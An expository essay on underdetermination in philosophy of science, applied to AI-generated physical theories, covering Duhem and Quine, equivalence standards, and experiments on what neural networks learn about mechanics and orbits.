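# Judging AI-generated scientific theories that match accepted predictions but differ in structure

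## What does it mean for two theories to make the same predictions and differ in structure?

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. Philosophers of science have argued about it since the early twentieth century, mostly over cases from the history of physics, and AI gives them a new case. Suppose an AI system offers physicists a theory that passes every test the accepted theory passes, where the accepted theory is the one scientists in a field currently use and teach. The AI's theory describes the world differently, with other laws, other quantities, or things nobody had thought existed. The measurements favour neither theory, so anyone choosing between them needs some other ground, and philosophers disagree about which grounds are sound.

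AI systems can already do much of the calculating that such a theory would take. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics, without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without, for under $3 a problem on average. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the leading models had managed only about 60% in preliminary results from September. Astra's score at first looked like nearly 90%, but when the organisers gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it correctly replied that the mistakes were in the solutions.

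The one problem that no agent solved asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. It required working from data back to a law, which is closer to building a theory than the usual physics calculation, which derives a number from a known law. The answer also depended on some wordplay, so the failure may not mean much. None of the 50 problems calls for a new physical theory, and Chandra and colleagues say that agents working alone have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Results are also weaker on longer projects. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that start with a literature review and end with a manuscript, and no AI configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 runs. An AI-generated theory that matches the predictions of accepted physics is therefore still mostly hypothetical, though that may change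 soon at the present pace of progress.

### Blaming an assumption, or choosing between rivals

Here, a theory is a set of claims about some part of the world from which people can derive predictions. A rival is a theory that competes with the accepted one to explain the same facts. Philosophers use "structure" to mean what exists according to a theory and how its quantities relate to one another, beyond the predictions it yields. Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's once gave similar forecasts of where each planet would appear in the sky, but they differed in structure because Ptolemy's had the earth at the centre and Copernicus's had the sun. The same temperatures given in Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in notation. Both examples come from the book chapter *Underdetermination in Science*, which treats a case of underdetermination as interesting only if the theories cannot both be true.

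The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses a shopping example to show how evidence can rule out some answers and still fit several others. Someone has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or several other combinations.

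A theory usually yields predictions only when combined with further assumptions, such as how an instrument works, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a book published in 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, only a group of hypotheses together. One of his examples was F. E. Neumann's proposal that the vibration of polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener derived from this that a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He tried it, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposal by measuring brightness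 by the average potential energy instead. Duhem compared the physicist in this position to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is at fault from the symptoms of the whole body and can't take the patient apart as a watchmaker would a watch.

W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extended the point beyond physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that meets experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, many different repairs would work, and a person determined to keep one belief can do so by changing enough of the others. Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that this may be true of what people are able to believe, but nobody has shown that such stubbornness is ever reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly defends Quine on the grounds that he saw the standards of reasonable belief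 as part of the fabric too, so Laudan cannot simply treat them as fixed.

Scientists face this choice in practice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, and in 1846 the calculations of Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers tried the same approach with Mercury, postulating a planet between it and the sun, which they named Vulcan. There was no such planet, and the oddity in Mercury's orbit had no good explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

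All of this is about what to do after a prediction fails, which philosophers call holist underdetermination. Contrastive underdetermination starts from a body of evidence and the discovery that more than one theory accounts for it. Solving either problem leaves the other where it was. A physicist who knew exactly which assumption to blame for a failed prediction would still not know whether some other theory fits the data just as well. And if she somehow knew that no other theory fits, she would still not know what to blame the next time a prediction failed. The AI's theory raises only the choice between rivals, because neither it nor the accepted theory has failed any test. (Duhem saw this problem as well. Light might be a stream of particles or it might be a wave, he wrote, but nothing forbids it to be something else that nobody has imagined.)

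### How far two theories can agree

Two theories are tied on available tests when they fit all existing evidence equally well, though a future test might distinguish them. They are empirically equivalent when their predictions match for every possible observation, including those that nobody will ever make.

A pendulum shows the weaker kind of agreement. One law makes the bob's acceleration back towards the middle proportional to θ, its angle from the vertical in radians, and another makes it proportional to the sine of θ. At 5 degrees, θ is 0.08727 and its sine is 0.08716, a difference of about 0.13%. At 60 degrees the difference is 21%. Under the θ law every swing takes the same time, whereas under the sine law wider swings take longer. For a pendulum one metre long, which takes about two seconds to go there and back, the predicted times differ by roughly a thousandth of a second for swings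 that reach 5 degrees and 0.15 of a second for swings that reach 60. Someone who tried only small swings with a hand-held stopwatch could not tell the laws apart, but wider swings or a more precise clock would reveal the difference.

Such rivals are easy to construct. Take any law that fits a finite list of measurements, made at the angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and add the term c(θ − θ₁)(θ − θ₂)…, with one bracket for each measurement. The extra term is zero at every measured angle, so the altered law fits just as well for any of the infinitely many values of c. A measurement at a new angle can eliminate all of these rivals, but adding one more bracket then gives infinitely many others. The relevance of this to real science is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about curves through data points and adds that scientists rarely arrive at fundamental theories by fitting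 curves, so the mathematics alone proves little about those theories.

A mass sliding without friction at the end of a spring can illustrate empirical equivalence. The mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1, x is the distance of the mass from its resting point, and v is its velocity.

In Newton's force form, the spring exerts a force of −x on the mass. Force is mass times acceleration, so the acceleration is −x at every moment.

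The Lagrangian form does not use force. It uses the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, here ½v² − ½x². Given where the mass starts, where it finishes and how long it takes, the mass follows the path for which the Lagrangian, added up over the whole time, does not change to first order when the path changes slightly. Over short enough times, this path gives the smallest possible total. For example, if the mass goes from x = 1 to x = 0 in π/2 units of time, the total is exactly 0 when its position follows the cosine of the time and about 0.057 when its speed is constant, so the mass does not move at constant speed. In general, the condition again gives an acceleration of −x.

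The Hamiltonian form uses kinetic energy plus potential energy, written in terms of the mass's position x and momentum p. Momentum equals velocity here, so the Hamiltonian is ½p² + ½x². The rate of change of x is the derivative of the Hamiltonian with respect to p, which is p. The rate of change of p is minus the derivative with respect to x, which gives −x. Since p is the velocity, the acceleration is again −x.

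If the mass is released from rest at x = 1, all three forms predict that its position is the cosine of the time, repeating every 2π (about 6.28) units. No measurement of its motion could favour one form over another. Yet the forms appear to describe different things. The force form describes a push at each instant, the Lagrangian form a condition on the entire path, and the Hamiltonian form two quantities of equal standing, each of which determines how the other changes. Whether the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms are two theories or one theory in two notations is disputed.

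The spring example does not settle whether empirically equivalent theories are ever more than rewordings of each other. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered a far stronger thesis than anything in Duhem, that every account of the world must have a rival that fits all possible evidence equally well but contradicts it. He saw that a trivial trick would appear to prove this. Suppose we take a physics textbook and swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new book contradicts the old one and makes the same predictions, but it is plainly the same theory with two labels exchanged. Quine therefore required that no reinterpretation of the terms could turn one theory into the other. He considered it "an open question" whether every theory has a rival of that kind.

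Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved the thesis for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities (things beyond observation) and whose axioms a computer could in principle list. The proof idealises a theory as a set of sentences in formal logic, with a vocabulary that divides cleanly into empirical and theoretical words. Philosophers have several definitions of empirical equivalence, and the result holds under at least two. An older definition requires the two theories to imply the same sentences in purely empirical words. Bas van Fraassen objected that "some things are not observable" would then count as an empirical claim. He proposed instead that for every situation one theory allows, the other should allow a situation whose observable part is the same. Johannesson's proof guarantees that a rival theory exists, but not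 that any physicist would find it worth considering.

### Theories in equations and theories in weights

The pendulum and spring laws are all written down. An AI system may also state its theory in equations or words, and physicists can then compare its structure directly with that of the accepted theory. But a neural network could learn to predict every position of a pendulum correctly without any person or machine having written down a law. Whatever it has learned lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. If the weights contain a theory, it is implicit, and people have to infer its structure from the network's behaviour or internal activity. Of two networks that agree on every small swing, one might contain something like the θ law and the other something like the sine law. A third might contain only a huge table of remembered cases.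 Even a system that can recite the sine law may not use it when it predicts. People therefore have to find out what an implicit theory posits, if it posits anything, before they can compare it with accepted science.

For either sort of theory, Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move someone between two rivals, A and B. In its odds form it fits on one line:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

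A theory's prior probability is how probable someone thinks it is before counting the evidence, and the prior odds between two theories are the ratio of their prior probabilities. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the evidence. Say a physicist starts at even odds between the two pendulum laws and times a swing at 60 degrees. If the result is a thousand times more probable on the sine law, her odds become 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If she instead times a swing at 5 degrees with a hand-held stopwatch, the two likelihoods are almost equal and her odds hardly change. When two theories are empirically equivalent, their likelihoods are equal for every experiment that anyone could perform, so her odds never change, and any reason for thinking one theory more probable than the other must be reflected in the priors.

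## Do AI systems arrive at different theories from the same data?

AI systems can arrive at different theories from the same data, at least when the systems are small neural networks. Since 2025, three groups of researchers have trained networks on textbook mechanics, where the correct law is known, and then examined what the networks had learned. In one experiment, the networks' theories mostly seemed to agree, although the design limited how much they could differ. In another, a network forecast orbits almost perfectly without learning anything like a law of gravity. In the third, the researchers could switch a network between two descriptions of planetary motion by changing how many past positions it received. All of these networks are tiny compared with the models that might one day propose a new theory, so the results may not carry over.

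### Fifty networks and a spring

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, designed a type of network whose theory people can partly interpret. The network predicts a moving object's acceleration from its position x and velocity v. The first part of the network computes a single number, S, from x and v. Energy is a familiar example of such a number, but training may produce a different one. A final layer then calculates how S changes when x or v changes, and uses the results to compute the acceleration. Each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, has its own S, but all systems share the final layer, so a network trained on several systems needs one way of computing acceleration from S that works for all of them.

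The final layer predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of a fixed set of 172 terms. Each term starts with one of four quantities: x, v, and the rates at which S changes with each of them, ∂S/∂x and ∂S/∂v. The quantity is used alone (4 terms), multiplied by one of six factors (24 terms), or multiplied by two of them (144 terms). The six factors are the three second derivatives of S and their inverses. The sum can express both the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, in which the acceleration is −∂S/∂x, and the Lagrangian form, in which it is (∂S/∂x − v·∂²S/∂x∂v) ÷ ∂²S/∂v².

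The textbook law for the spring described earlier, whose acceleration is −x, needs only one term. A network that predicted the spring's motion well learned a law that looks nothing like this when written out. It has 42 significant terms, meaning those that make up 99% of the total weight, even though the training penalised long formulas.

Most of the difference came from redundant terms. Suppose S is x² + v² + xv. Its second derivatives are the constants 2, 2 and 1, and multiplying x by a constant only gives a multiple of x, so dozens of the candidate terms differ only by a constant factor. The order of multiplication also makes no difference in one dimension, so at least 60 of the 172 terms are duplicates. When Fu and colleagues compared the 42 terms, they found that nearly all of them rose and fell together.

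Training on harder systems reduced the number of significant terms. A pendulum's energy is not quadratic, so its second derivatives vary as it swings, and terms that were interchangeable for the spring no longer are. Fu and colleagues started networks on the spring, then added a pendulum, an object under gravity and a spring that obeys special relativity, one at a time. In one network that they followed closely, the number of significant terms fell from 20 to 6 for the spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity. By the end, it used almost the same six or seven terms for all four systems. Some other networks worked for the spring but failed on the pendulum or gravity, probably because their methods only suited the earlier systems. Networks trained on the spring first kept relying on multiples of x, whereas those that started with harder systems relied more on v and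 ∂S/∂x.

To test whether separate networks agree, Fu and colleagues trained 50 on each system, with different random starting weights. The final weights varied a great deal. The researchers then reduced each network's 172 contributions to the single pattern that accounted for most of the variation, and compared these patterns across networks. Most matched closely, apart from a few with the sign flipped, and the researchers concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

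According to an appendix in the paper, however, the shared pattern in these simple systems is mainly the true acceleration. Any accurate network has to produce the true acceleration, since that is what the training rewards. The comparison therefore shows that the networks agree in their predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree in structure.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether each network's S was closer to kinetic energy plus potential energy, as in the Hamiltonian form, or to kinetic minus potential, as in the Lagrangian. When the networks had only a spring or a pendulum to learn, more than 90% were Hamiltonian-like. As the researchers added harder systems, the majority became Lagrangian-like. They also measured how well they could rebuild each textbook recipe from the networks' own terms, using R², a score on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always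 guessing the average. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian recipe scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73. For the relativistic spring, the scores were nearly identical, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

The set-up favoured this outcome. The networks received velocities, but the Hamiltonian recipe needs momentum. For an ordinary spring or pendulum with a mass of 1, velocity and momentum are the same number, so both recipes work. For the relativistic spring and the double pendulum they differ, so the Hamiltonian recipe can't give accurate accelerations. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the shift unsurprising. This may not fully explain the shift, because they report that it begins with the gravity problem, where velocity and momentum are still equal.

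They also found no sign of a third description of mechanics. However, every available option combines derivatives of a single number, so no other kind of theory could have turned up. The 50 networks differed only in their random starting weights, while AI systems from two different companies would differ in far more.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Most AI systems have no list of terms to choose from. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million adjustable weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position from the positions of a star and its planets so far. On solar systems it had never seen, its R² was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known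 position.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's force law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

They looked at how the network extrapolates. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to continue a few examples in one way rather than another. A physicist who sees a handful of values of some unknown quantity in a solar system will probably guess that it depends on masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a network tends to extrapolate in the same way. It goes like this:

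1. The researchers choose a theory and list the quantities that fix what happens next according to it. For Newton's mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.
2. They invent 100 small tasks. In each one, an artificial quantity depends on the state through a randomly chosen formula, and the network gets 100 examples.
3. They retrain a separate copy of the network on each task.
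4. Each copy predicts its own artificial quantity for the same set of new orbits.
5. The researchers take pairs of inputs and measure how similar the copies' predictions are for the two. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. If the network relies on the state, it should treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle does.

The network failed this test. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in almost the same state.

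An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on transcripts of games, and the networks' top choice of move was legal more than 99% of the time. They then retrained one network to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the differences between boards that affect which moves are legal next, but had not reliably kept the rest. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, since that training rewarded only predicting the next position.

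Vafa and colleagues also tested for the force directly. They retrained the network on 1% of the true force arrows along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they retrained it on about 9,000 simulated pairs of bodies to predict the force's strength. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits data, on the network's predictions. The search could use the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r.

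The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned five different formulas from five samples of 1,000 predictions each, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with an oracle that estimates the force from the two most similar states among its examples. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's estimates.

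The network's predictions more likely follow no simple law than five different laws of gravity. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when no short formula fits well, and all five samples came from the same retrained network.

The test of the force's strength was also rather unfair. A planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could not have inferred the planet's mass from positions, whereas the oracle was given it. But this can't explain all of the network's failures. In the test with force arrows, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses dropped out, and the network still did badly. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their motions. The search then returned m₁/e^r, which is no closer to Newton's law.

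### Forces or ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, like words in a vocabulary. Before training, bin 3,000 is no more closely related to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours.

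Liu and colleagues used linear probing to check how well Vafa and colleagues' network represented position. A linear probe fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a chosen quantity. If the R² is close to 1, people can read the quantity off the network's activity. For the position coordinates, it was only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

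They therefore built a transformer that takes coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they added random noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up when the network continued from its own predictions. Each simulated planet moved alone around a fixed sun. Under these conditions, the outcome depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

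Newton's mechanics needs only two positions to predict a planet's next one. If a planet was at position p a moment ago and is at q now, its next position is approximately 2q − p + aΔt², where a is the acceleration and Δt is the time between positions. For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and its x-coordinate goes from 0.980 to 1.000 in a time step of 0.2. Without any force, it would continue to 1.020. The sun's pull reduces this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, giving 0.980, which is correct to three decimal places. To predict a planet's next position given only the previous two, a network has to compute something equivalent to that pull.

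Linear probes recovered the strength and direction of the force with an R² of about 0.999 from the network with a context of 2 positions, but only about 0.9 from the network with a context of 100. The 100-position network instead encoded the lengths of an ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that gives the direction and degree of its elongation. Probes recovered these with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 in the 2-position network. At context lengths in between, the networks shifted gradually from Newton's quantities to Kepler's. The same simulated orbits had led to two descriptions of planetary motion, one based on the force at each moment and the other on the curve that the planet follows. The two differ only in degree, since an R² of 0.9 is still high.

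The ellipse-fitting network predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise. Small errors in two neighbouring positions can badly distort a planet's apparent speed, and the mistake grows with every step, but errors in 100 positions largely average out.

Anyone who judged the two networks by accuracy would thus have preferred the one based on ellipses. Yet physicists generally regard Newton's theory as deeper, because the same law also covers the tides, falling objects and the pull of one planet on another. Liu and colleagues' data could not show this wider reach, since a planet that orbits alone around a fixed sun follows a perfect ellipse. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions give different predictions when a second planet disturbs the first, as Neptune does with Uranus. Accuracy therefore seems a poor guide to depth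 when the test cases resemble the training data this closely. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would do better in unfamiliar situations.

A follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026), also found that design choices affect what a network learns about forces. The researchers trained networks of about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' on single-planet orbits. They scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34. The average rose to 0.54 when they measured the planet's position relative to its star and added training on how the network's own internal activity changes over time. This is still far from Newton's law, and the comparison rests on a single training run.

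Christou and colleagues also found that a more accurate network does not always follow the laws of physics more closely. Giving one version of the network extra information about how the bodies move relative to each other cut its average squared error from 0.20 to 0.06 (in squared units of the earth's distance from the sun). But angular momentum, which stays constant for a planet orbiting a star, drifted more in that version's forecasts than in those of the less accurate version.

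### Finding only what one looks for

Linear probing requires researchers to decide in advance which quantity to look for, a weakness that Liu and colleagues concede. They could test for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already thought of them. If a third network had predicted orbits by a method unknown to physics, both sets of probes would have produced mediocre scores, and the researchers would have learned only that the method was neither Newton's nor Kepler's. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since its first step is to choose a theory. The limitation is serious for AI-generated rivals to accepted science, because the most interesting ones would be those nobody had thought of before.

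A probe can also find a quantity that the network does not use. Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be readable from the same internal activity, and that a good match does not show which of them drives the predictions. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might partly recover it from any network that tracks position well. That may be why the ellipse-fitting network scored as high as 0.9 on forces. A stronger test would be to alter the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

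Drawing on cases like the orbit network, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that research into the inner workings of AI models interprets the model rather than the world, and that a model may contain no explanation to extract. In their view, researchers have to encourage explanatory structure while the model is learning. Liu and colleagues' result partly supports this, because a restriction during training did produce forces. But they chose a context of 2 because they knew Newton's mechanics needs only two positions. If they had chosen by forecasting accuracy, they would have picked 100. In a field without an accepted theory, nobody would know which setting to choose.

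### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments in full on a current frontier model. The inductive bias probe requires retraining many copies of a model, which outsiders generally can't do when a company keeps the weights private. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a small substitute experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models at the time. Each model received the orbits from five solar systems, with 450 observations per system and the true strength of the force for ten of them. The models were not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining observations were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for these models' estimates than for the small transformer's, but this may only reflect the smaller amount of data.

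In more recent tests, language models state their laws in words or code. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as gravity that weakens in an unusual way or invisible particles. The model chooses experiments, then submits both a program that predicts how particles move and a short explanation of why. It passes only if both are good.

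Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 36%, but GPT-5.5 had the smaller prediction error, at 0.002 against 0.01. The average quality of their explanations was almost the same, so it would be easy to exaggerate the gap between prediction and explanation from these figures. The gap was clearer when the researchers varied the number of rounds of experiments. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the model settled on a type of law early and then only adjusted the numbers.

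In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. They scored each proposed formula separately on how well it fitted new data and whether it met the scientific requirements of its field. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem fitted differently, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons (counting ties in validity as half), compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 66% when the gap in fit was large.

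Huang and colleagues also hid an invented law in a simulated version of each problem and checked how much of its structure the models recovered. Models that fitted real data well tended to recover more of the structure (correlation 0.83 across models). But across problems, how well GPT-6 fitted the real data was almost unrelated to how much structure it recovered from the simulated version (correlation 0.06). This may be partly because the two scores come from different data. GPT-6 recovered 72% of the structure on average, compared with 58% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

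A harder test leaves out the instruction to look for a law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, let 12 models explore a simulated room with altered physics. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra to find a law and gave it a clue about where to look, its rate rose to 28.6%. When Astra failed, it often had good evidence for part of a law but left open when the law applies. It seldom proposed a wild theory.

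Yang and colleagues also recorded a small case of two theories that fit the same data. A red ball and a blue ball collided twice, and each changed colour at the first collision and changed back at the second. Either the balls had swapped colours or each had flipped independently. Astra then made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which only the swap explains. For the final scoring, Yang and colleagues accepted any mechanism that made the same observable predictions as the real one, so their results don't show which of several empirically equivalent theories a model prefers.

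### Do separate AI systems converge?

All these tests have a known right answer. Evidence about whether AI systems agree when nobody knows the answer comes mostly from statistics. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents with different underlying models and prompts independently tested the same hypothesis on the same data. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in earlier studies of this kind. Changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the conclusions, even among analyses with sound methods.

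AI agents can disagree in a different pattern from human analysts. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares AI agents with 29 human analyses of whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents'. On a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), the agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters around 40 and 70, while the human ones were spread more evenly. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that even the same model with the same settings can produce different results from one run to the next. But these disagreements, which often come from different choices in preparing the data, are about whether an effect exists and how large it is, which is very different from proposing theories with different laws or entities.

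*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes that varied data would push an AI system towards one unifying theory, which is a reason to expect more agreement about fundamental physics. If a system had to predict both planetary orbits and the bending of light by gravity with the same internal quantities, it might need something like general relativity, which covers both. Fu and colleagues' experiment gives this hypothesis some support on a very small scale. Their networks needed fewer terms when trained on more physical systems, though the order of those systems still affected which terms remained. A frontier language model could not test the hypothesis cleanly because its training data already includes general relativity.

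## When are two theories only one theory written in two ways?

Two theories with the same predictions may be one theory written in two ways, in which case nobody has to choose between them. Textbooks usually treat the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics this way. If the textbooks are right, Fu and colleagues' networks, which moved from one form to the other on harder systems, may not have changed theories. Philosophers agree that some apparent rivals are the same theory, as in Quine's example of two physics books with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped. They disagree about how many other apparent rivals are the same theory and how to identify them.

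### What an easy proof suggests

Norton (2003) argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that two theories are strong candidates for being one theory if a short proof shows that they make all the same predictions. A theory makes infinitely many predictions, so nobody can check them all one at a time. A proof needs a compact description of them, which in practice has to come from each theory's laws and quantities. A short proof therefore has to connect the two theories' laws, which is only likely to work if their structures are similar. Either each theory can be translated into the other without loss, or one of them contains something extra. Since the other theory makes the same predictions without the extra part, Norton thinks that part probably corresponds to nothing physical.

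One of Norton's examples is Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electricity and magnetism, which includes an ether with a true state of rest. Rods that move through the ether shrink and clocks slow down, by exactly the amounts that make the motion undetectable in any experiment. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without an ether. To turn Lorentz's theory into Einstein's, one accepts the readings of the moving rods and clocks as correct and drops the state of rest. Most physicists decided that the two were variants of one theory, but Lorentz kept insisting that they were different. Norton concedes that "nothing compels us" to agree with the majority.

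The argument covers only theories whose agreement has a short proof. Two theories with completely different structures might agree on every observation without anyone being able to prove it. The extra part is also sometimes needed to derive the predictions. Norton considers a theory in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. It makes the same predictions as ordinary geology, but in it the earth has no ancient past. Anyone who uses it still has to work through that ancient past to know which fossils to expect, and the fossils are good evidence that the past was real.

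Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, ask when scientists may treat apparent rivals as one theory. Nobody has to give anything up to accept that a French biochemistry textbook and its German translation describe the same enzymes. In real scientific disputes, treating rivals as one theory usually means giving something up. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity begins with a magnet and a conductor in relative motion. In the accepted physics of the time, a moving magnet created an electric field around itself and a magnet at rest did not, although the current in the conductor was the same whichever of them moved. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation. Accepting this means giving up the idea that there is a fact about whether the magnet or the conductor is really moving.

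Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that nobody can know that a difference will stay undetectable, since new instruments and new auxiliary assumptions keep changing what people can observe. Frost-Arnold and Magnus accept the point but note that applying it strictly would have ruled out Einstein's argument too. They offer two considerations instead of a rule. First, scientists should not merge two theories if they have reason to expect that better instruments will reveal the difference, as physicists expected to detect neutrinos long before they could. Second, they should not merge them if the part they would drop is helping them develop the theory. So the right answer can change over time. Physicists in the mid-nineteenth century could reasonably hope to measure the earth's speed through the ether, and would have been wrong to dismiss it. The second consideration would be hard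 to apply to a new AI-generated theory, because nobody would have tried to develop it yet.

### Standards of equivalence

The most lenient standard is empirical equivalence, which requires only that two theories have the same observable consequences. The positivists accepted this standard because they thought that such theories have the same meaning. Most later philosophers have proposed stricter standards.

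In the 1970s, Clark Glymour added a requirement of translation, which Weatherall (2014) explains in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* All the terms of each theory must be definable in the terms of the other. Under these definitions, every theorem of one theory must translate into a theorem of the other, and translating a statement into the other theory and back must produce a statement equivalent to the original. For example, suppose one theory of people's heights uses only "shorter than" and another uses only "at least as tall as". Ann is shorter than Bob exactly when she is not at least as tall as he is, so each term can be defined using the other and translation loses no content.

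Barrett points out in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that, under Glymour's strict standard, a version of Euclid's geometry about points is not equivalent to a version about lines. Two points determine a line, and two crossing lines determine a point, but the standard does not allow new kinds of objects to be built from pairs. The standard is also hard to apply to physics, because physicists rarely write their theories in formal logic.

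Hans Halvorson and Weatherall therefore introduced a more lenient standard, categorical equivalence, which compares the situations each theory allows and the maps between those situations. A map takes one situation to another while preserving everything that matters according to the theory. For example, shifting the whole solar system three metres to one side preserves all the distances and speeds within it. Two theories are categorically equivalent if we can match the situations and maps of one with those of the other without changing anything observable. The match need not be unique, as long as going from one theory to the other and back leads to a situation that the starting theory treats as the same as the original.

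Categorical equivalence may be too lenient a standard. Two theories could both describe infinitely many hidden switches, each of which is on or off. One theory places no restriction on the switches, while its rival has a law that if switch 1 is on, all the others are on too. Both allow the same infinite number of arrangements, and no map connects one arrangement to a different one, so we can pair each arrangement in one theory with exactly one in the other. The theories are therefore categorically equivalent, even though only one has a law. Weatherall himself later expressed doubts, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), about whether the situations and maps alone capture a theory's structure.

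Lawrence Sklar and Kevin Coffey raised the more basic worry that no formal comparison can settle whether two theories are equivalent. The equation for a mass on a spring also describes the electric charge in a simple circuit. A dictionary that replaces "position" with "charge" translates one theory perfectly into the other, but springs are not circuits, and only the meanings of the symbols show this. On Sklar and Coffey's view, equivalent theories must also give the same account of what exists. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) calls this interpretational equivalence. It is the most demanding standard in one respect, since a perfect formal match is not enough. It is also the vaguest, because people can disagree about what exists according to a theory, as Lorentz and Einstein's followers did.

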